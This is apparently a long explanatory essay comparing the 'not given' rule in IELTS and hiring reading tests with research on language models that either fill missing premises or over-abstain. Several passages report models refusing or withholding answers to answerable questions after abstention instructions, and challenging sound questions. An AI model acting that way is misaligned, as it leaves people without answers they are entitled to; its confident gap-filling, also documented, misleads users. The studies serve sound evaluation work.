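Suppose that, according to a text, 90 people queued overnight in the rain for concert tickets. The statement "Most of them wanted to see the concert" would be "probably true" on the Watson-Glaser scale, although some may have planned to resell their tickets. "Most of them were under 30" would be "insufficient data". In IELTS, both statements would be "not given".

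The Watson-Glaser test also has a deduction section, where candidates decide whether a conclusion necessarily follows. Candidates therefore apply both a looser and a stricter rule in the same test, but each section's instructions make clear which one applies.

### The procedure that students learn

The British Council's *T/F/NG (and Y/N/NG) questions*, a lesson plan from one of the exam's owners, has students work through seven steps:

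1. Underline the key words in the statement.
2. Turn the statement into a yes/no question.
3. Think of synonyms for the key words.
4. Decide which paragraph is relevant, based on an earlier skim of the text.
5. Scan that paragraph for the key words or their synonyms.
6. Read closely around them.
7. Answer the yes/no question, then write "true" for yes, "false" for no and "not given" if the text doesn't settle it.

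Most of these steps help students find the right place in the text. For the judgment itself, another IELTS guide recommends working out in advance what would make the statement true and what would make it false. If the statement is that the number of people using foreign languages has increased, it is true if the article reports an increase and false if it reports a decrease or no change. Students should choose "not given" only after looking for both kinds of evidence.

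This method works only if the student considers everything that would contradict the statement. Another of the guide's examples is the statement that people now think learning a second language is good for cognitive development. The guide counts this statement as false if people now think learning one is harmful. But the statement would also be false if they now thought it made no difference. A student who looked only for harm might answer "not given" in that case, which would be over-abstention.

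The British Council teaches students to set outside knowledge aside with a one-sentence passage, "The Wifi code is Dublin." The correct answer to whether Dublin is the capital of the Republic of Ireland is "not given", even for students who know that it is.

This goes against ordinary reading advice. For general exercises, the British Council's *True or false*, a page for teenagers, recommends using what you know to judge whether the sentences are true, then reading the text to check. That is sensible for most reading, so students have to learn when not to do it.

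Readers also have to check more of the text to answer "not given". Moore and colleagues explain that choosing between "true" and "false" usually means comparing the statement with about one sentence. To choose "not given", a reader has to establish that the information is absent, which requires some appraisal of the whole text.

The exam makes this search easier because the statements follow the order of the text. A student who has found the answers to items 2 and 4 knows roughly where to look for item 3. Someone checking whether a long contract covers water damage has no such order to narrow the search.

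### A worked example

One of the British Council's practice items is "Most animals are active during the daytime." The relevant paragraph describes "numerous creatures", including humans, as largely diurnal (active in daylight). It then describes nocturnal animals, such as bats and possums, and animals active at dawn and dusk.

Readers may be tempted to answer "true" if they read "numerous" as "most". They may be tempted to answer "false" because the paragraph divides animals into three groups, which can suggest that none of them is a majority.

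Suppose there are a million animal species. If 700,000 of them are diurnal, the paragraph is correct and the statement is true. If only 400,000 are diurnal, they are numerous, so the paragraph is still correct, but the statement is false. The answer is therefore "not given". The British Council gives essentially the same reason, that "numerous" might refer to most species but might not.

### Where the teaching is less strict than the rule

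Teachers don't always apply the official definitions strictly, but IELTS's *A closer look at True, False, Not given* does when it works through a passage about Marie Curie. It correctly answers "not given" to the statement that she became interested in science as a child, although the passage reports that she won a gold medal at school and later two Nobel Prizes.

Another statement attributes Curie's place at the Sorbonne to a financial contribution from her sister, and the guide's answer is "true". According to the passage, Curie paid for her sister Bronia's medical studies in Paris in return for a promise that Bronia would later help her get an education, and Bronia kept the promise. But the passage doesn't specify what kind of help Bronia gave, and she might have offered a room in Paris instead of money. The guide's explanation replaces "help" with "paid", so its answer relies on a missing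 premise.

Teachers can also be too quick to choose "false". IDP's *True/False/Not Given & Yes/No/Not Given*, a guide from another of the exam's owners, quotes a sentence attributing 30% of cancer deaths to smoking. The statement to be judged is that smoking-related diseases cause 30% of all deaths in the United States. IDP answers "false" because the sentence is about cancer deaths and the statement is about all deaths.

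A difference in subject isn't a contradiction, though. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 deaths are from cancer and smoking causes 60 of them. The statement is true if smoking also causes 240 deaths from other diseases, for a total of 300, but false if it causes only 100, for a total of 160. The quoted sentence is compatible with both totals, so on its own it supports only "not given". IDP also advises that a statement may be false if information is missing, which conflicts with the official definition.

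These answers come from teaching guides, and the exam itself may be more consistent, but its question writers also find the boundary difficult. *An empirical investigation of the process of writing Academic Reading test items* (Green and Hawkey, 2010) compared three untrained item writers with four experienced ones. The experienced writers described disagreeing with reviewers about whether a point was implicit in the text but clear enough to test.

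Writers also try to avoid questions that someone who knows the subject could answer without reading the text, but one experienced writer told Green and Hawkey that reviewers had accepted some texts even though he could answer the questions from his own knowledge. Researchers who test language models face the same problem.

Item writers can reduce disagreement by changing the text. One described drafting a task loosely based on a passage and then making sure that the passage fitted it. Two of the experienced writers cut their source texts by about 50% and 60%. Exam passages are therefore partly designed to have clear answers, so a reader or model that does well on them may do worse on an ordinary report that nobody has edited for this purpose.

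### Does coaching work?

None of these guides reports whether students who follow its advice get more "not given" items right. Higher overall reading scores wouldn't show this, because students might just have become faster at finding the relevant paragraph. A proper test would compare coached and uncoached students on both false-commitment and over-abstention rates.

Some advice improves scores without improving judgment. öbv's *Make Your Way 5, Schulbuch mit Audio-CD und CD-ROM*, an Austrian school textbook, advises students who have to guess not to choose "not given". The British Council's page for teenagers describes "doesn't say" as usually harder than the other answers but less common. If "not given" is right for one item in five and the rest are split evenly between "true" and "false", a blind guess of "true" is right 40% of the time and a blind guess of "not given" 20%.

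IELTS gives a mark for each right answer and doesn't deduct marks for wrong ones, so following the textbook's advice would raise students' scores. It would also make them give a definite answer when they are unsure whether the text supports one. According to the incentive explanation, scoring affects language models in the same way.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a hiring test

Hickman and colleagues compared two OpenAI models with 38,896 people who had taken the 24-item verbal test when applying for real jobs. Nearly all the applicants were seeking jobs for recent or soon-to-be graduates, and their average age was about 23. GPT-4 averaged 19.5 correct answers, which put it at about the 95th percentile, and GPT-3.5 averaged 12.4, which put it at about the 45th. Someone guessing at random would average eight.

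The researchers tried six prompts, each at two settings for the randomness of the model's answers. The table shows the average number of correct answers for each prompt.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question whether the statement is true, false or "cannot say" | 7.0 | 17.5 |
| Test instructions and a request to work step by step | 13.2 | 19.0 |
| The same, plus a request to review and improve a first answer | 12.9 | 18.8 |
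| The same, plus a request to explain the method first | 13.8 | 19.5 |
| The same, plus the role of an experienced corporate analyst | 13.5 | 20.0 |
| The same, plus a worked example | 14.0 | 22.0 |

Without the test instructions, GPT-3.5 scored slightly below the average expected from random guessing. Hickman and colleagues suggest that it may have judged the statements against the world in general instead of the passage, which would be gap-filling on a large scale. But the short prompt also left out the request to work step by step, which the researchers had found to help on this test, so the experiment can't show which omission caused the drop.

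GPT-4 lost only 1.5 points with the short prompt. The "cannot say" option or the presence of a passage may have been enough to make it judge the statement by the text. The worked example, the closest of the six prompts to coaching, raised its score by three points, to above the 99th percentile. Asking it to criticise its own first answer made almost no difference.

High scores like these don't show that GPT-4 avoided gap-filling, because the article reports only total scores, not results for "cannot say" items. Suppose "cannot say" was the correct answer to eight of the 24 items. An applicant who never chose it could still score 16. A score of 14 was at the 63rd percentile, so an applicant with 16 would look better than average at verbal reasoning despite a false-commitment rate of 100%.

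GPT-4 got about 4.5 answers wrong on average. If eight items were "cannot say", its false-commitment rate (the share of those items it gave a definite answer to) could be between 0% and about 57%. A model at the 95th percentile might therefore be filling in missing information on more than half of the "cannot say" items.

The comparison with people also has limits. The applicants had to finish in 18 minutes, and the study does not show how many of them had practised. The percentiles therefore compare the models with a mixture of applicants, not with trained readers. Hickman and colleagues warn that the test items could have entered GPT-4's training data, because applicants may have pasted them into GPT-3.5 to cheat.

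The models were somewhat more likely to miss the items that applicants found harder, but difficulty for people explains only a small part of the models' mistakes. The correlation between an item's difficulty for people and a model's score on it was −0.35 for GPT-4 and −0.24 for GPT-3.5, where −1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relationship.

### When nothing follows from two premises

Syllogisms allow a more precise comparison, because logicians know which ones have a valid conclusion. Each premise takes one of four forms (all, some, none, or some are not), which gives 16 pairs. The terms can come in four orders, so there are 64 syllogisms. Only 27 support a conclusion about the two terms that the premises don't directly connect, and for the other 37 the right answer is "nothing follows".

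No conclusion about artists and chemists follows from the premises "some artists are bakers" and "some bakers are chemists". If a town's only resident is an artist, a baker and a chemist, both premises are true, every artist is a chemist and every chemist is an artist. If the town instead has only two residents, a baker who is also an artist and a baker who is also a chemist, the premises are still true, but no artist is a chemist. Each of the eight possible conclusions about artists and chemists is false in at least one of these cases.

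Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, gave all 64 forms of syllogism to four sizes of Google's PaLM 2, with 30 sets of words for each form. They compared the models' answers with those of 139 people from an earlier experiment. People and models chose from the eight possible conclusions and "nothing follows".

On the 27 syllogisms with a valid conclusion, people were right about half the time, and the best model about 75% of the time. The correct answer to the other 37 is "nothing follows". People were reluctant to give that answer, but the models almost never gave it, so the models' accuracy was close to 0%, below the 11% expected from choosing at random among the nine options.

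The models' advantage over people therefore depends on leaving out more than half of the syllogisms. A model that got 75% of the 27 right and none of the 37 would score 32% overall.

Mental models theory, from psychology, is one explanation of why people find it hard to answer "nothing follows". According to this theory, people imagine a few individuals who fit the premises and draw a conclusion from that picture. To discover that nothing follows, they must then imagine a different set of individuals for whom the premises hold but the conclusion fails, and many people stop before doing this.

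People also draw the wrong conclusion from some premises that have a valid one. Given that no artists are bakers and all bakers are chemists, most people conclude that no artists are chemists. This would follow if all chemists were bakers, but that isn't one of the premises, so an artist could be a chemist without being a baker. The valid conclusion, assuming there are some bakers, is that some chemists are not artists. Only 3% of people's answers were right. All four PaLM 2 models also had very low accuracy on this syllogism, and the larger ones did no better than the smaller ones.

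The near-zero result partly reflects the experiment's design. Eisape and colleagues found that the models were especially unlikely to answer "nothing follows" with the step-by-step prompt they used, and they describe another method that can elicit that answer. They also limited each response to 75 tokens, or roughly 55 words, which leaves little room to find a counterexample.

The PaLM 2 models had learned only to predict text and had no later training on human preferences, so incentives from such training can't explain their reluctance. They may have been imitating human writing, in which people usually state premises in order to draw a conclusion from them.

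### Do better models make more human mistakes?

*Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 models released up to spring 2025 and found that models did not simply become more logical as they got stronger. The study used a theory of human reasoning to generate 383 problems on which the theory predicts that people will make a specific mistake.

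Suppose a woman is either quiet and clever, or tall and athletic, and we learn that she is quiet. Many people would conclude that she is clever, but she could be tall, athletic and quiet without being clever. According to the theory, people make this mistake because they treat the two descriptions as possible answers to a question. When they learn that she is quiet, they keep the description that mentions this and discard the other too early. In a similar puzzle about playing cards, 60% of people accepted the unsupported conclusion.

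This is gap-filling, because the conclusion needs the missing premise that the second description doesn't apply. Attestation bias can't explain it, since nobody has read anything about this woman. Richardson and colleagues also set many of the problems in invented worlds to guard against memory, such as an alchemist's laboratory with substances called "cosmic dust" and "vital mercury". The prompt also made it clear that the premises might not support any conclusion.

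On average, the models gave a logically correct answer to 40.6% of the problems, with scores ranging from 18.6% to 91.7%. These scores had no relationship with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. But among the wrong answers, the share that matched the predicted human mistake tended to be larger for higher-rated models (rank correlation 0.36, where 1 would mean identical orderings).

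Stronger models differed in the kind of mistakes they made, but Richardson and colleagues found no significant relationship between a model's rating and how many of its answers were predicted fallacies. The correlation between rating and kind of mistake is moderate, and the experiment doesn't identify its cause. The researchers suggest that stronger models may have learned from more human reasoning that contained fallacies, or that later training may have made the models' reasoning more alike.

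The order of the premises affected the models' answers, as it does people's, although it doesn't change what logically follows. With the order reversed, 68% of GPT-4.5's fallacies and 50% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's became correct answers. Some of this change may have come from asking again, since a model's answers can vary. But the reduction in fallacies was statistically significant for most of the models, so a reader who wants to check an inference could try giving the model the same facts in a different order.

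The study only partly tests "not given" judgments. It counted any conclusion that follows from the premises as correct, so a model could get credit for repeating a premise. The study also used only problems on which the theory predicts a mistake, so the 40.6% figure is a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary questions.

If the pattern holds for newer models, human review will be a weaker safeguard than it seems, because reviewers easily notice strange mistakes but may well accept a conclusion that 60% of people would also have drawn.

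PaLM 2 almost never correctly answered "nothing follows", but that result is a poor guide to current models. Some of them did well on simple problems in the 2026 tests by Ozeki and colleagues and on ClosureBench.

These results don't show whether current models match trained people. Testing that would require giving both the same new passages and scoring "not given" items separately from the rest. Hickman and colleagues combined all the items into one score, and the people in the syllogism experiment had only a short introduction to the task.

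### A rule for one exam

Students and models both have to follow a rule that conflicts with the usually good habit of using what they already know. A student who knows that Dublin is the capital of Ireland has to leave that fact out of the answer if the passage doesn't state it, and so does a model that learned it in training. Fine-tuning by Cheng and colleagues showed that practice can help models follow the rule more reliably, as it can for students.

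But a student learns the rule for a particular exam. The instructions are printed above the questions, and "not given" is one of the answer choices. The rule no longer applies after the exam, so the student can use common sense to read a recipe or a train timetable.

A model has to work out from each prompt whether to answer only from the text provided. Suppose a teacher writing a reading test and a customer who can't eat gluten both paste in a bakery's description of its rye loaf, which doesn't mention gluten, and ask whether the loaf contains any. The teacher wants "not given", but the customer needs to hear "yes", because rye contains gluten. A list of possible answers that includes "cannot say" would be a strong clue that the model should use only the text, but most users don't provide one.

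Training a model to apply the exam rule more often can therefore make it worse at other tasks. The two models that Gu and colleagues trained to stop when information was missing also began to decline some answerable questions. Teachers have little reason to fear that practising for IELTS will have this effect on students.

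## Whether an instruction to use only the text solves the problem

The simplest remedy for gap-filling is to tell a model to use only the text, as students are told in exams. How well this works is also evidence about why models fill gaps.

The opposing view holds that models fill gaps because that is the normal way to read a request. If so, a clear instruction to use only the text should stop them. If models instead fill gaps because they can't identify what follows from a text, the instruction should leave many errors in place or replace them with others, most likely over-abstention (answering "not given" when the text does support an answer).

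If a model improves when told to use only the text, that would not show that its default answers were reasonable. A model that notices a missing premise and answers anyway should also improve when given that instruction.

### One added sentence

*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested what models do when reference material covers only some parts of a question. In one scenario, someone moving to the UK asks whether they must pay the health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether their family is covered. One version of the material states that the surcharge applies and that family members have the same healthcare entitlement as the main visa holder. It doesn't explain what the payment buys, so it doesn't support the tempting conclusion that healthcare is free for all of them.

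Five such scenarios, each with three-part questions and six selections of material, made 30 cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B answered every case five times, and a judge model assessed each part separately. For a part the material didn't cover, the right response makes no claim, whether it says so or leaves the part out. For a covered part, the judge distinguished between answering from the material alone, adding an unsupported claim to a supported answer, and failing to answer. A single score for the whole response would hide these differences, because a model can answer two parts correctly and invent an answer to the third.

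The default prompt supplied the material without explaining how to use it. The other prompt added a one-sentence instruction to answer "only from the reference material above" and to point out any part that the material didn't cover.

| Error | Haiku, default | Haiku, instructed | Llama, default | Llama, instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claim on an uncovered part | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
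| Unsupported claim added to a covered part | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |
| No answer to a covered part | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |

This strongly supports the opposing view. Haiku went from 140 unsupported claims on 196 uncovered parts to none, and it still answered every covered part. It could already follow the rule, but the default prompt didn't include it. Llama improved almost as much, although it stopped giving some answers that the material supported. The result also fits what Kirichenko and colleagues found earlier, that a system prompt about when not to answer increased abstention. It may also explain why GPT-3.5 did so badly on the hiring test without the test's instructions.

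Most of the remaining errors strengthened a claim. A model concluded from "most programmes require 6.5" that the required English score was 6.5. A model answered a question about using a bot with an unqualified "no", based on the fact that many job sites prohibit them. These answers stay close to the material, so a reader who checks it for a score of 6.5 may well miss that "most" was dropped.

Added claims are also hard to count. When Mohammadi replaced the judge with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the measured rate of added claims in the instructed runs rose from 2% to 17% for Haiku and from 8% to 19% for Llama. Mohammadi also labelled 30 parts from these runs by hand. The original judge agreed with these labels on 20 parts and the stronger judge on 22, and most of the disagreements were about added claims.

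The study is a pilot. One person wrote the cases and did the hand labelling, the two models are small by current standards, and both judges come from Anthropic, which also makes Haiku, so the true rate of strengthening is uncertain. But the effect on uncovered parts is too large to be a quirk of the judge, since the stronger judge also found that Haiku's unsupported claims fell, from 85% to 2%.

### Missing passages and misleading ones

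Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, reached a similar result with three small models and 1,000 questions, each with five passages from Wikipedia. In one condition, the passages were on related subjects but didn't contain the answer. A prompt that told the models to answer only from the passages kept the answer rate at 3.6% or less in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. In the sixth, Phi-4-mini answered 26.7% of the questions. Adding an explicit rule to abstain when the passages were insufficient brought the rate to 1% or less in all six.

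The simpler prompt may have worked so well partly because of the answer format. Every response had to include a choice between "answer" and "abstain", so even a prompt with no advice on abstention reminded the models that they could abstain.

When the passages did contain the answer, the explicit rule lowered the share of questions that the models answered from 91.7% to 79.3%. Of the 378 answers that became abstentions, 54% had been wrong and 46% had been right. Asking the models to reason about whether the passages were sufficient before answering made them abstain slightly more often, mostly on questions they could have answered.

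In another condition, Setiawan edited passages to support wrong answers. For example, one question asks who sang "I'm Gonna Run Away from You", and the edited passage names Anne Archer instead of Tami Lynn. With the explicit rule, the models still answered 41.6% of such questions, and 63% of those answers contained the planted name.

Setiawan counts every answer in this condition as a failure, because the aim was to test whether models detect unreliable passages. But "Anne Archer" would be the right answer on a reading test. A reader who uses only the text has no grounds for rejecting what it states, so that instruction can't protect anyone from a false document. About a third of the answers matched neither the planted name nor the correct one. These are more likely to be gap-filling, although some may differ only in wording.

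### When permission to abstain is not enough

Instructions help less when noticing missing information takes expertise. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) removed the correct option from half of 990 medical exam questions. The prompt told five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, to choose the best answer or abstain if none was appropriate. The models still chose a wrong option about 70% of the time. A prompt that put more emphasis on abstaining when uncertain reduced the rate to about 48%.

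For four of the models, accuracy on the intact questions fell by only one percentage point on average, so they had become more selective, not just more cautious. The fifth, Grok 3, improved the most, with wrong choices on one dataset falling from 75% to 29%, but it also lost more accuracy on the intact questions. *Dr. No* (2026) reports that telling models not to guess when answering questions about images made them much better on unanswerable questions, but their accuracy on answerable ones collapsed.

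The medical questions test knowledge rather than reading, and a model may choose a wrong option because of a factual error, so the 48% doesn't measure how often models fill gaps in a passage. But Handler and colleagues found a related problem in simulated conversations with patients. When a question lacked context but contained no sign of an emergency, the models gave premature guidance 73% to 96% of the time. Across all the conversations, the safety prompt lowered the rate of premature guidance by only four to eight percentage points.

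A model answering from a page of reference material can look for the topic and report that it's absent. But when a patient describes trembling hands, the model has to work out which missing facts would change the advice, and one general instruction to use only the text is unlikely to be enough for that.

### Adding an "Unknown" option

Giving models a "not given" option, as exams do, can lead to the opposite error of abstaining when the text settles the answer. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) found this in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*. In the 2026 revision of the study, they gave three models 1,000 logic problems, half from FLD, a set of artificial deductions, and half from FOLIO, which uses more natural language. The facts settled every problem as true or false. The models first chose between these two answers, then did the problems again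 with "Unknown" (or, for FOLIO, "Uncertain") as a third option.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy with two options | Accuracy with three | Abstention with three |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FLD | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% |
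| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% |

Accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models abstained on 34.5% of the problems. Ling and colleagues call this abstention inflation and argue that it comes from the extra option, not from real uncertainty. In support, they report that replacing "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean" changed abstention by only 6.2 points at most. One model wrote that it would choose "Cerulean" as a "placeholder for uncertainty".

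The wording of the prompt is a simpler explanation for this. The question still listed three verdicts, "true, false, or undetermined", and "Cerulean" was the only label left for the third. The experiment shows that models can infer the purpose of an oddly named option. To show that any extra option causes abstention, the researchers would have had to remove "undetermined" from the question too.

Adding "Unknown" to ordinary four-option questions on science, medicine and other subjects lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points. Changing the labels of the logic problems to A, B and C made little difference, so the contrast doesn't come from the letters. It may come from the kind of question, because someone solving a logic problem has to consider "undetermined" as an answer, while someone answering a four-option exam question can usually assume that one option is right.

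Ling and colleagues also ran problems whose correct answer was "Unknown", 300 from each dataset. The models abstained on 85.1% of these, so their false-commitment rate was about 15%. They also wrongly abstained on 34.5% of the other problems, which is their over-abstention rate. Without the option to answer "Unknown", every answer to an "Unknown" problem would have been a false commitment.

These figures may not hold for the public versions of the models, which most people use. The researchers accessed the models through a partner company that hosts them itself, and they warn that this made performance very different.

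### How many of the abstentions hid a known answer?

Ling and colleagues retested the models on the problems they had abstained on, this time without the "Unknown" option. The models answered about 66% correctly, which the researchers take as evidence that the models could solve some of the problems they had abstained on.

But with two options, guessing alone is right half the time. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share p of these problems and guesses on the rest. Then

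p + (1 − p)/2 = 0.66, so p = 0.32

On this estimate, the models knew the answer in about a third of the cases where they had abstained and had good reason to be unsure in the rest. In an appendix to the study, the same correction gives values of p from about 5% to 67%, depending on the model and dataset.

GPT-5.4-nano on FLD had the lowest value and by far the largest fall in accuracy. Its answers to the repeated problems were right 52.5% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. So in the largest example of abstention inflation, the model was mostly declining to answer problems it couldn't solve.

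If the models had been guessing on all the problems they later abstained on, giving up those guesses would have lowered accuracy by 34.5 × 0.5, or about 17 points. Accuracy actually fell by 19.8 points, so lost guesses could account for most of the drop.

Ling and colleagues describe 32% as a strict lower bound, but this assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly. A model with enough evidence on every problem to be right 66% of the time would get the same score without knowing any answer for certain. The second attempt was also easier than the first, because the prompt said that the problem could be "reasoned out", which rules out "Unknown" and encourages another try.

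The abstentions were still wrong, because the facts did settle these problems. The models had treated their failure to find a proof as evidence that none existed. When Ling and colleagues asked why they had abstained, the models cited insufficient information rather than the problem's difficulty in at least 94.6% of replies in each combination.

For example, one FLD problem includes the fact that Kendra is presidential if a certain greenbottle is "a thirstiness" (the vocabulary is deliberately absurd). When given two answer options, GPT-5.4-nano derived the thirstiness in four steps and answered "true". When given three, it wrote that no fact in the list stated that the greenbottle was a thirstiness, and answered "Unknown". It had looked for a sentence stating this instead of trying to derive it. Models also abstained more often when the proof had more steps, as one would expect if they stop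 searching too soon.

### Evidence from the models' reasoning

Ling and colleagues also argue that the models reach the right answer in their reasoning and then replace it with "Unknown". They had a smaller language model read each written chain of reasoning and decide which verdict it supported. The smaller model failed to find the correct verdict in 34.4% of the reasoning written with two options and 37.0% of the reasoning written with three, a much smaller change than the drop in the tested models' accuracy.

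The comparison covers all the problems, including those the models went on to answer. When the models abstained, the reader found the correct verdict in their reasoning 40.6% of the time and the opposite verdict 37.4% of the time. These rates are too close to show that the models had worked out the answer before abstaining, as the researchers acknowledge in their appendix.

An example that Ling and colleagues checked by hand shows how difficult the reading can be. The premises say that Jack is human and that he is "either a human or a phone". The statement is that Jack is a thing and an iPhone. GPT-5.4-nano reasoned that the premises didn't entail this and answered "Uncertain". The dataset's answer is "false", and Ling and colleagues count the reasoning as having reached that answer. But a statement that is not given isn't entailed either. The statement about Jack is false only if "either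 ... or" means that he can't be both. If he can be both, "Uncertain" is the right answer.

The researchers also measured how strongly Olmo-3-7B favoured the word "unknown" over the two definite verdicts at each of the successive layers in which it processes text. Offering the third option increased this preference mainly in the last eight of 33 layers. The increase was largest in a version with supervised fine-tuning and very small in one that had gone straight from text prediction to reinforcement learning.

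This suggests that imitating example responses teaches models to use the option. It is weak evidence that late layers override a correct answer, because only one of the two prompts mentioned the word "unknown", and that prompt also explained when to use it. That prompt would make the word more likely whether or not abstaining was correct. Ling and colleagues didn't test whether the middle layers favoured the correct verdict, and they name this as the next step.

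### Asking a model to check the premises

Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested a different instruction, one that deals with false premises. Wagner gave models 120 real Reddit questions that rest on a false assumption and 120 that do not, and told them to "briefly point out what is wrong" with any such assumption instead of answering.

Without the instruction, Llama 3.1 8B never explicitly challenged a false premise. With it, the model challenged 74% of the false premises, but also 57% of the sound questions. In one reply, it denied that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is an antibiotic. Qwen2.5-7B challenged 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound questions, so its objections did not help identify the faulty questions.

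Wrong challenges are a bigger problem in normal use, where most questions are sound. About a quarter of the questions in the full dataset have a false premise. Out of 400 questions with that mix, Llama would correctly challenge 74 of the 100 with a false premise and wrongly challenge 171 of the 300 sound ones, so about 70% of its challenges would be mistaken.

Wagner then gave the instruction only when a probe of the model's internal state indicated a likely false premise. Llama now challenged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions. In the same 400 questions, it would raise 84 objections, and half would be right. The probe helped separate false premises from sound ones, which the instruction alone couldn't do, but Llama also missed more false premises.

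These were small models that had to rely on their knowledge of the world, so their error rates don't apply to larger models or to questions about a supplied text. A "not given" judgment would be easier in one respect, because the model only has to notice that the text doesn't support a premise, without having to know whether the premise is false.

### Quoting the support first

A model that has to quote the words supporting its answer can't simply invent a source. Sinha and McDonald (2026) required this of 13 models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports*. For each of 614 questions about X-rays and other scans, the models had to either quote the exact words in the report that answered it or mark it unanswerable.

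The models still answered 12% to 26% of the unanswerable questions, and they declined 6% to 20% of the answerable ones. Quoting guarantees that the words are in the report, but not that they answer the question. For example, if the question is about stones in the gallbladder and the report describes a bile duct stone in a patient who no longer has a gallbladder, a model can quote the report accurately and still give an unsupported answer. The study didn't test the models without the quoting rule, so it doesn't show how much the rule helped.

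Sinha and McDonald used that gallbladder question as a worked example of when to abstain. Adding it to a prompt that already had two answerable examples made 12 of the 13 models decline answerable questions more often. Together they withdrew 272 answers, about three quarters of which had been reasonably accurate, and gave 55 fewer false answers overall. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) reports a similar effect in the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, which became "over-prudent" when the prompt included negative examples.

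Consulting other models worked better. When Sinha and McDonald kept an answer only if enough of the other 12 models had also answered the question, the rate of false answers fell by four points with no detectable loss in the overall score. This requires running many models, and it won't help when most of them fill in the missing premise.

### Naming the missing premise

A prompt can also ask the model to identify missing information before deciding whether it can answer. Making a small model label questions before answering reduced its accuracy in Madiraju's work, but a more elaborate design by Jain and Garimella (2025), in *Knowing What's Missing*, did better. They asked Llama 3.1 8B five times what information a passage lacked, picked the most typical response, and asked GPT-4o whether the passage really lacked it. If GPT-4o found the information there, they counted the passage as sufficient.

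On a set of difficult questions that require combining several facts, this method was right 72.1% of the time, compared with 59.5% for asking GPT-4o directly whether the passage was sufficient. On questions about BBC news stories, the figures were 78.8% and 63.9%. Some of the gain may come from using six model calls instead of one.

The method got 57.6% right on FaithEval, a dataset of passages that lack the needed information, compared with 78.1% for the direct question. The checking prompt had allowed "reasonable inferences". For example, one passage lists the companies that operate railways in Victoria, but the question asks who owns the lines. GPT-4o accepted that the operators probably own them. When Jain and Garimella told GPT-4o to reject inferences and require an explicit match, the score rose to 90.2%.

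That increase doesn't by itself show better judgment, because every FaithEval passage tested was insufficient, and a model that labeled every passage insufficient would score 100%. The same change raised accuracy on SQuAD 2.0, which includes answerable questions, from 69.5% to 84.1%. This is more convincing, although accuracy with the direct question was already 82.9%.

The best wording depends on what counts as an inference in the test. Another question in the study is how much Metallica earned from a 2004 tour. According to the passage, the band's earnings rose to $43.1 million that year thanks to the tour, and the expected judgment is that this is enough to answer the question. A strict reader would object that the total may include record sales. But requiring explicit matches is stricter than the "not given" rule, which allows paraphrase and simple arithmetic.

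### Asking for the missing fact or answering conditionally

An instruction to ask for missing information may stop working as the conversation continues. Yin (2026), in *Verification Behavior Across Five Qwen2.5-Instruct Checkpoints*, told models to list the missing information and give no advice until the user supplied it. The requests were very vague, such as asking for help finding out why an experiment had produced unexpected results. If the model asked for details, the user replied that there were none and told it to continue.

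The 7-billion-parameter model kept asking for the missing information, without giving advice, in 11 of 15 conversations. The 32-billion version did so in five and the 14-billion version in none. In most of the other conversations, these models asked for the information and then gave an analysis or advice without it. There were only three requests, each repeated five times, so the ranking of the models may mean little. The user had also contradicted the original instruction by then, and general advice might have been the most useful reply. Still, counting only a model's first response would have made the instruction look much more effective than it was.

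Prompts can also ask for conditional answers. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Ask, Condition or Abstain* that prompting alone didn't make models give them reliably, so they trained models with a graded reward. Asking for the missing fact earned 1 point, a formula containing the unknown quantity earned 0.6 and abstaining earned 0.3. A definite answer lost 0.3 points if it stated its assumption and 1 point if it didn't.

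For the question about Jones's 14 items, "14 times the price" would earn 0.6 points, while "$42, assuming $3 each" would lose 0.3. The "not given" rule allows the second reply, so the penalty reflects a view about which replies are useful.

After this training, Qwen3-8B scored 51.7 on a test of questions with missing premises, compared with 8.7 after training only on answerable questions. Training it to say "I don't know" produced a score nearly as high, 48.7, even though the test ranked replies the same way as the graded reward. Tong and colleagues found that abstention increased quickly at the start of training, while formulas and requests for the missing fact increased more slowly. Declining to answer seems easier to learn than working out what the answer depends on.

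## What happens when a decision depends on missing facts

An official reading a benefit claim makes the same judgment as a candidate in a reading test. The file may show that the claimant qualifies, show that they don't, or leave the question open. If it's open, the official has to ask for the missing fact or pass the case to somebody else. A definite decision at that point commits to an answer the file doesn't support, and the claimant bears the consequences.

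### Unemployment claims with facts removed

In *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested language models on unemployment insurance in Colorado, which pays people who lose their jobs through no fault of their own. The state's labour department gave the team access to its staff training materials. The researchers wrote 250 questions and, in 56% of them, withheld one to four facts that the decision depended on, so the right answer was "inconclusive".

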